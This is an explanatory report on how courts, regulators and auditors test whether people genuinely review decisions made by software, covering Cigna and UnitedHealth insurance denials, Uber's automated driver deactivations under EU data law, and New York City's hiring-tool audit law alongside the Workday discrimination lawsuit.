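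None of this can show whether a denial was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it, saying it was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show a previously documented deficiency, although doctors need a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

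The facts that decided the case were in the patient's file, and comparing two codes could not have revealed them. An investigator with only Cigna's log could show that hardly anyone had examined 300,000 claims and still be unable to identify one that Cigna should have paid.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* is a lawsuit about Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. UnitedHealth says a doctor reviews every case that ends in a denial, so the dispute is largely about what happens before a case reaches the doctor. After leaving hospital, some patients need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. Medicare pays for this only while they meet certain conditions, and someone has to decide when they no longer do.

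naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handles these cases with a tool called nH Predict. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes in the newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

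UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes what happens next. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the patient's stay. On that date, the coordinator collects documents from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who, unlike the coordinator, can deny coverage. UnitedHealth says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company says it does not use the tool to make adverse coverage determinations.

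About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors. The company has not said publicly how many denials these doctors make or how long they spend on each.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter also cites naviHealth documents, first reported by the health news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, though staff would have more freedom in each case if the target applied to the average of many patients.

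Both sides could be right about who signed the denials. Suppose the tool predicts 17 days, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 16, and a doctor then finds that the patient no longer qualifies. If the tool had predicted 25 days, the file might have reached the doctor a week later. The doctor decides in both cases, but the prediction affects when. A coordinator under pressure to match the estimate would also have a reason to refer the patient instead of approving more days.

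The doctors' time stamps would not show this. An auditor would need each patient's predicted stay, review dates and last day of coverage. If coverage often ended on the predicted day, that could simply be because the tool predicts well. Comparing these records with those from before UnitedHealth used the tool would help to show whether that is the reason, and the plaintiffs have fought for records from that period.

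### What the court made UnitedHealth disclose

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the plaintiffs can try to prove that the company broke this promise.

The two sides then argued over documents. In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted.

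| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Papers on its design, goals, approval and use, and the names of its developers | Source code, rules, underlying data and the medical guidelines it is based on |
| Handling of claims | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Papers on other kinds of facility, where the company does not use the tool |
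| Staff | Performance, pay and disciplinary records of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Internal oversight | The AI Review Board's papers on nH Predict and the names of its members | |
| Investigations | Papers on government inquiries into nH Predict, or into AI in claims for care after hospital | Papers on internal inquiries into other algorithms and AI tools |
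| Money | Papers on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and on expected savings | The value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
| Who decided | Names of the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients, and of everyone who trained staff to use the tool | Names of the staff involved in all other cases |

The plaintiffs can use these records to learn what managers told coordinators to do with the estimates and how the company rewarded them for it, but they cannot rerun the tool or test its predictions. The court found the source code and data irrelevant because the surviving claims are about a contract. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026), a law firm's commentary, also links the scope of disclosure to whether the insurer kept its promises. UnitedHealth's own wording therefore largely determined what outsiders could examine.

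The court held that the AI Review Board's papers bear directly on UnitedHealth's alleged conduct, rejecting the company's objection that the board was irrelevant to the contract claims. A court may one day read the minutes of similar committees at other companies too.

The limit of 300 patients was a compromise after UnitedHealth said thousands of employees had taken part in such decisions. The order does not specify how to choose the 300. A random sample of that size would have about a 95% chance of including at least one example of any practice that affected 1% of patients, but that calculation does not apply if UnitedHealth chooses the patients.

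The order also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The court used this to explain why older documents were relevant, but did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions. The Senate figure doesn't show whether it does, because UnitedHealth took on naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software.

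One of the plaintiffs' theories, set out in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), is that members overpaid for their insurance because they were promised one kind of claims review and got another. If the court accepts this, the plaintiffs would not need to prove that particular denials were wrong, and evidence about the company's general practice could be enough, without thousands of medical files. UnitedHealth wants to argue that the law bars such challenges to prices filed with a regulator, but the plaintiffs say it raised this defence too late. Under the timetable in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to apply to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

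### Appeals as evidence of wrong denials

The "90% error rate" that news reports and social media posts often give for nH Predict comes from the complaint. According to Potter, the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of patients who appealed won, but that only about 0.2% appealed.

At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The appeals alone are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

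Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more informative because more people appealed. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, leaving the other 88% untested. More than 80% of the appeals succeeded, so at least 307,000 denials, nearly one in ten, were overturned.

People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. They may have stronger cases or a doctor willing to write letters, and either would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. Some reversals also depend on records that the insurer did not have the first time, so the original decision may have been reasonable. But many people with good cases give up because they are ill or the bill is small. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Van Terheyden, a physician, lost his first appeal and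 won only when the case went outside the company. If he had stopped after the first appeal, his denial would have counted as correct in Cigna's records.

A random sample of all denials would avoid the bias of looking only at those that patients appeal. Independent doctors could estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points by reading 400 patient files. At half an hour per file, this would take 200 hours, twice as long as Cigna's doctors spent on all 300,000 denials.

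### State laws that require a doctor's decision

The rules that applied to PxDx mostly concerned the quality of review. California required insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim. Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica it was hard to imagine how a review lasting seconds could comply. Maryland's law on employers' group plans requires an insurer's doctors to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly. The state's insurance regulator said doctors would struggle to meet this standard if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output.

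Cigna ran PxDx for more than a decade despite these rules. A former official who helped conceive the programme said his colleagues thought it might be in a "legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved it. Maryland's regulator was responding to a reporter's description of the system. A regulator who looked at a single PxDx denial would have found a doctor's name on it, as the law seemed to require.

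A California law that took effect in January 2025 bars health insurers from letting AI tools deny care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a physician or another qualified clinician to make that decision. Cigna and UnitedHealth say their doctors already do this, so the law's effect will depend on whether regulators ask for evidence beyond a signature.

Federal law also limits what states can achieve. Medicare law overrode most of the state-law claims against UnitedHealth, and Cigna argued that ERISA overrode those against it too. For many patients, the more useful protection may be a promise in their own insurance documents that a doctor will make the decision. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's policies also contained this promise.

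## Ride-hailing drivers in the Netherlands: when a court accepts that a human decided

No court has yet ruled on whether doctors at Cigna and UnitedHealth made the decisions issued in their names. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced a similar question about Uber in 2023. Uber said two employees had looked at each case before it removed a driver from its platform for fraud. For three of four drivers, the court found too little evidence that those employees had influenced the decision.

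The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still request human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

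The rule applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so if any human involvement counted, a company could avoid it by paying someone to click a button. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that EU guidelines therefore require more than a symbolic act. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Lecture slides by the Dutch law professor Zwenne (2022) quote another part of the guidelines, under which a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the machine's recommendation and takes other factors into account.

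### Two employees in Krakow

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers obtain their data, brought three cases for drivers from Britain and Portugal. Four drivers challenged Uber's decision to remove them, six wanted data from Uber, and three wanted data from its rival Ola Cabs. The court decided all three cases on 4 April 2023.

*Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes how Uber said it removed drivers. Software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of a risk team then decided whether to deactivate the account, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud. Both had to agree, according to *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of the first ruling. The lower court accepted in 2021 that this was real human involvement, but the appeal court overturned that finding, as the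 drivers' barrister Turner (2023) explains.

In principle, this was a stronger safeguard than Cigna's batch approvals because two people had to agree and each had to consider more than the software's signal, but Uber had difficulty proving that they had done so.

| What makes review real | What Uber described | What the court found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A specialist risk team in Krakow | The employees' qualifications and level of knowledge |
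| Information | Protocols that required staff to consider other facts | Any sign that staff had asked three of the drivers for their side |
| Authority | Two employees who made the final decision | An explanation of how they had influenced these decisions |
| Use of discretion | A manual investigation of every fraud signal | Examples or numbers of cases decided after a conversation with the driver |

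WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarizes the appeal ruling. Uber had to show that its employees had done more than approve the software's findings, and the court concluded that it had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber lost on this point because its evidence was thin; the court did not find that the employees had been careless.

A good decision log would have helped Uber by giving the court specific evidence. It could have shown, for example, that staff cleared 300 of every 1,000 drivers the software flagged, and which trip records they opened before clearing them. The override rate alone would not have proved that the reviews were good, as the European Commission's experiment showed, but it would have been evidence that staff could disagree with the software and sometimes did.

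The remaining driver lost on Article 22 because Uber had held a personal interview before deactivating the account, which the court accepted as sufficient evidence of human intervention. An interview is easy to prove and can give the reviewer information that the software lacks. But it is a rough measure of care, because an employee may interview a driver after making up their mind, or study the trip records closely without interviewing anyone. Still, the ruling gives companies a reason to interview drivers, which would at least give an innocent driver a chance to explain.

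The published accounts of the case give neither the number of drivers Uber removed in this way nor the time its employees spent on each.

### What the drivers won, and what Uber gave them

The court ordered Uber to show the three successful drivers the personal data behind their deactivation, in a form that let them check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. They were also entitled to know which factors had counted and roughly how much weight each carried. In the other two cases, drivers won information about how Uber sets pay and allocates rides, and about Ola's earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores", according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023). Both companies also had to disclose the internal profiles and performance tags they kept on drivers.

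Uber objected that fraudsters could use such details to get around its checks and that competitors could profit from them. The court gave the concern some weight but found that it could not justify withholding everything. Metikoš points out that the companies could protect their secrets by giving a partial explanation.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not given two drivers the explanation it had been ordered to provide. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had sent them more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the logic of the software. Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge held that it owed €584,000, or 146 days at the €4,000 daily rate, and the amount would keep growing until Uber complied.

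Uber has played down the wider meaning of the rulings. TaxiPoint's *Uber adamant ‘meaningful human review’ exists following fresh calls* quotes the company as saying they concern only a few British drivers whose accounts it deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances.

### The €825 million fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of a second group, made up of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

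The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued its first fine in the case in December 2023. The €10 million fine was partly about drivers' access to their own records. The authority found that the form for requesting data took too many steps to reach in the drivers' app, and that the wording of those steps did not lead drivers to it (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023). In 2024 it issued a second fine, of €290 million, over data transfers to the United States.

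In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or had low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority's account, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Amsterdam court had to judge the quality of a review, whereas the regulator found that there had been no review. The absence of a review should be easier to establish from a log than its quality, because if an account closes within a second of a fraud signal, nobody had time to look at it.

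Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, and the regulator has not published its own total. PPC Land calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

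The regulator could investigate the whole system, which no driver could do with a data request. But the fine came six years after the French complaint, and by then Uber had stopped the practice.

### When a score is the decision

Two later rulings by the EU Court of Justice have made it harder for companies to avoid scrutiny of automated decisions by citing human involvement or trade secrets.

The first, *SCHUFA*, concerned a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, arguing that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into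 a contract. The court reasoned that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe one for a decision it had not made and the lender did not know how the score worked.

This test does not depend on who signed the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. An auditor could check a lender's log for the same pattern by counting how often staff departed from the score. If they almost never did, either the score was very good or staff weren't really considering anything else, and under *SCHUFA* the applicant may not need to know which. The ruling concerned a score passed from one company to another. Its reasoning might also cover a fraud score passed between Uber departments, but the ruling did not decide that.

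Regulators and courts have applied Article 22 to other businesses that use credit scores, as in the Austrian order against the credit agency KSV1870. According to PPC Land, a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, arose when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into that result. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, for example whether a higher income would have led to approval.

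If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests case by case. An Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets first was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This arrangement is also useful for checking decision logs, because the regulator or court sees the material before deciding what the applicant may see.

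### What one driver can find out

An explanation helps a driver contest a particular decision. If Uber says it closed an account because the driver took long detours on 14 trips, the driver can check the trips and point out that a road was closed. But the driver cannot check whether the explanation describes the software accurately, or whether the same rule wrongly removed 50 other people. Someone would have to run the software or examine a sample of all deactivations to find out.

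The Amsterdam court also held that the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic applies only if the decision was solely automated. A company that adds a genuine human review therefore no longer owes this explanation of the software behind the decision. This gave the driver whom Uber interviewed a weaker claim to learn how the fraud software worked, even though that software may have started the case against them. Metikoš criticises the court's reading and prefers that of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

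Drivers can learn more by combining their records. The foundation WIE International has filed a collective action in Amsterdam for people who have driven for Uber in seven European countries since December 2020. It claims that Uber sets pay and allocates rides through unlawful automated decisions. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, WIE International's summary of the claim, reports a preliminary analysis by the consultancy Oxera of trip data that drivers obtained through access requests.

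Oxera estimated that the automated system reduced hourly pay for 48% of drivers in the Dutch data, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the UK data, it put the share at 66.7% and the average annual loss at £5,337. Uber "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

No single driver could have produced these figures, because a fall in one person's earnings might come from different hours or a quiet month. Data from hundreds of thousands of trips could show a change that affects many drivers at once. But the foundation commissioned the analysis for its own lawsuit, and drivers who ask for their data may be unusually dissatisfied with their pay. The figures also depend on an estimate of what drivers would have earned without the system, which cannot be found in trip records alone.

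Pooled requests can establish that a practice exists and give a regulator reason to investigate, but, like appeals against insurance denials, they cannot show how common it is. That would require a random sample from Uber's own log, and Article 22 gives nobody the right to draw one. Article 22 also does not specify what a company must log, though the EU AI Act addresses this for high-risk systems.

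### The law at the end of 2026

British drivers have had a different rule since 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Companies can now make most significant decisions without such involvement, as long as they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

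A British court could still examine what two employees in Krakow had actually done. If it found their review symbolic, Uber might only have to offer those safeguards, whereas under the EU rule it would also have to show that one of the exceptions applied. The Act therefore moves much of the protection to after the decision, when a driver may already have lost several weeks' income.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws that would loosen Article 22. The article would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving individuals a right. According to PPC Land, it would state explicitly that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for a platform to argue that instant suspensions are necessary for its contract with drivers. The change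 was still a proposal in August 2026.

By contrast, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance in March 2025 saying that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it. Another draft, from April 2026, covers explanations and how trade secrets limit them.

For drivers in the EU, the Platform Work Directive may soon matter more than Article 22. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, whether the worker is an employee or self-employed. The people who oversee the platform's systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The platform must also give drivers written reasons for these decisions and reply within two weeks if they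 ask for a review.

At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems affect people. "Supported" covers cases like the interviewed driver's, in which a person decided with software's help. Representatives receive the results, and labour authorities can ask for them.

This comes closer to an audit than anything a driver can obtain under the GDPR, but the platform still does the evaluation. A platform could comply with the rule on human decisions by having someone approve each suspension in a second or two. Inspectors would then need the evidence the Amsterdam court asked Uber for, showing what the reviewers knew, what they looked at and how often they disagreed with the software.

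## Hiring software: New York City's audit law and the Workday lawsuit

The EU's platform rules leave Uber and its competitors to evaluate their own automated decisions, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of certain automated hiring and promotion tools. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers may not use such a tool to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. It was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded.

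The law puts these duties on employers. In the federal lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected applicants are trying to hold a software vendor responsible instead.

### What employers must do

Before using a tool, an employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) lets candidates ask for a different selection process, but the city's rules don't require the employer to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

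Employers hire the auditor themselves. The auditor cannot have helped build or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law but does not approve auditors, according to its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 80 of the men (40%) and 30 of the women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

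US employers often use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law requires auditors to calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, but not for age or disability.

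The ratio cannot show whether the software treated any one applicant correctly. It would have been 1.00 if the software had advanced any 40 of the 100 women, even the 40 least suited to the job.

When a tool gives each applicant a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, all 20 could be men.

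An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, as long as it contributed its own. If an employer advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, its own ratio is 0.50. If the other companies in the pool advanced 4,000 of 10,000 men and 4,000 of 10,000 women, the published ratio will be above 0.99.

Missing data can matter just as much. In an example in the city's rules, a tool advances 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. The calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the other rates stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.80.

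DCWP does not let auditors fill such gaps by inferring people's race or sex. An employer that never asked applicants for this information can use other companies' data if it has not used the tool before. Otherwise, it can use test data, for which the agency has set no requirements. The published ratio may then describe people who never applied to that employer.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because one decision can change a small group's ratio a lot. In the city's example, the tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more would have raised it to 0.90. But the exclusion means some of the smallest groups get no published ratio.

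### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The employers were drawn at random from a list of mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. Students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors.

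Researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody outside these companies knows how many of them had to post one.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies if a company bases 40% of its decision on a software score, 30% on a test and 30% on work experience. If the company changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and may reject nearly the same people. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

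The compliance rate would be about 10% if half of the 267 employers used a covered tool, and 100% if only 14 did. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit cannot be counted as a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be breaking the law. Of 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another had stopped using its tools for New York jobs.

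The audits that employers published probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer's lawyers might well recommend withholding an audit, because the fines for one violation a day come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

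### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system ineffective.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Applicants rarely know that software has screened them, and those who did complain might not have reached the right office. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never got through to DCWP. Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer.

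DCWP had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and included the one DCWP had found, the agency had detected about 6% of them.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. These employers had at least tried to comply. The comparison shows that DCWP missed faults in posted audits, but not how many employers used a covered tool and posted nothing.

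DCWP acknowledged that it had limited technical expertise, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). It had arranged for help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it did not consult that office or use its own enforcement workbook when deciding whether companies had broken the law. Some of the potential violations concerned the auditor's independence or whether the employer had posted the results properly, which an inspector can often check without knowing statistics. DCWP might have caught those with better procedures, even without more experts.

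The agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask some companies to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

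DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. With two complaints and one problem found in two years, it had little evidence either way. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving DCWP no authority to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the agency could and rarely did.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained more money and staff, a Research and Analytics Division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. Analysts could help the agency judge the audits employers post, but they will not have a list of the employers that should have posted one.

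### The case against Workday

Local Law 144 requires no action on a bad ratio, so someone has to bring a case under another law. *Null Compliance* notes that the city's approach counted partly on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In April 2025, President Trump directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop enforcing civil rights law based on unequal outcomes alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits such as *Mobley* therefore matter more.

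More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, many of them to receive job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. He and other applicants allege that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

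A recruiter probably did not read his application at that hour. But the time alone does not show that an AI model rejected him, because the employer might have set a simple rule, such as requiring a certain licence. To tell which it was, an investigator would need a log entry identifying the rule or score behind the rejection.

The case against Workday depends largely on the claim that it was an agent of the employers using its software, meaning that it acted on their behalf. Federal discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. The plaintiffs argue that employers handed Workday part of the job of deciding whom to reject. They allege that applicants often cannot advance unless they satisfy its screening algorithms (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They also claim that the tools were trained on biased data or copied employers' past discrimination.

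The court found it plausible that Workday's tools take part in hiring decisions, so it refused to dismiss the case, according to the legal research service Midpage. The EEOC had supported Mobley on this point. At this early stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Workday was anyone's agent.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. She found they had enough in common because they all alleged the same policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. In July 2025 she extended the group to people screened by HiredScore, a product from a company Workday had bought. More than 15,000 people have joined, and The Deep Dive put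 the number potentially affected at hundreds of millions.

Workday has also tried to have parts of the case dismissed. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a March 2026 order changed very little. In June, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims. The plaintiffs now want to represent wider groups of applicants in claims over race, sex, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

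### What the plaintiffs can see

The judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its AI features. The list was to go to an administrator, according to the news site HR Dive. It can help identify applicants whom the software might have scored, but it does not show anyone's score.

In May 2026, the court let Workday withhold the data from its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that legal privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. UnitedHealth, by contrast, had to hand over its AI Review Board's papers. The Workday ruling gives vendors a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, which would leave outsiders with less to examine.

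The plaintiffs also have no age data, even though their claim that has progressed furthest is about age. Workday says this is why the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the company's November filings. Without applicants' ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for people over 40.

The 15,000 people who joined the lawsuit can state their ages, but an expert would also need the selection rates of younger applicants and of older applicants who did not join. Graduation dates on CVs might provide rough estimates of their ages. A New York bias audit would not have supplied these rates, because it leaves out age.

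### Workday's defence

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge separately for each job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also argues that the case lumps together three different features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them using different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

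The company adds that for most of the people who joined, there is "no evidence" that any of these features scored or screened them. A good decision log could settle this for each person by recording whether the feature was on, what score it gave, whether a recruiter saw the score, and who or what sent the rejection. Gaps in the records help the company because the applicants have to show that software influenced the decisions about them. In Amsterdam, by contrast, Uber had to show that people had influenced its decisions, and it lost because it could not.

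Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair argument against treating every rejection as evidence of biased software, but it cannot rule out bias. If 3% of older applicants got an interview without the software and 2% got one with it, nearly all would be rejected or ignored in both cases, but the software would have reduced their interviews by a third. An expert would need to compare interview rates by age at the two sets of employers to detect this, which again requires the missing data.

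On 9 March 2027, the judge will hear Workday's request to break up the age group and the plaintiffs' request to represent wider groups. If Workday wins on both, applicants may have to sue individually, and few people would do that over a single rejection.

### Vendor or employer

Several parts of the hiring process can produce a biased result, and different companies control them.

| Part of the process | Who controls it | Who may have to answer for it |
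|---|---|---|
| Building and training the tool | Vendor | Vendor, if a court treats it as the employer's agent |
| Switching it on and setting the criteria | Employer | Employer |
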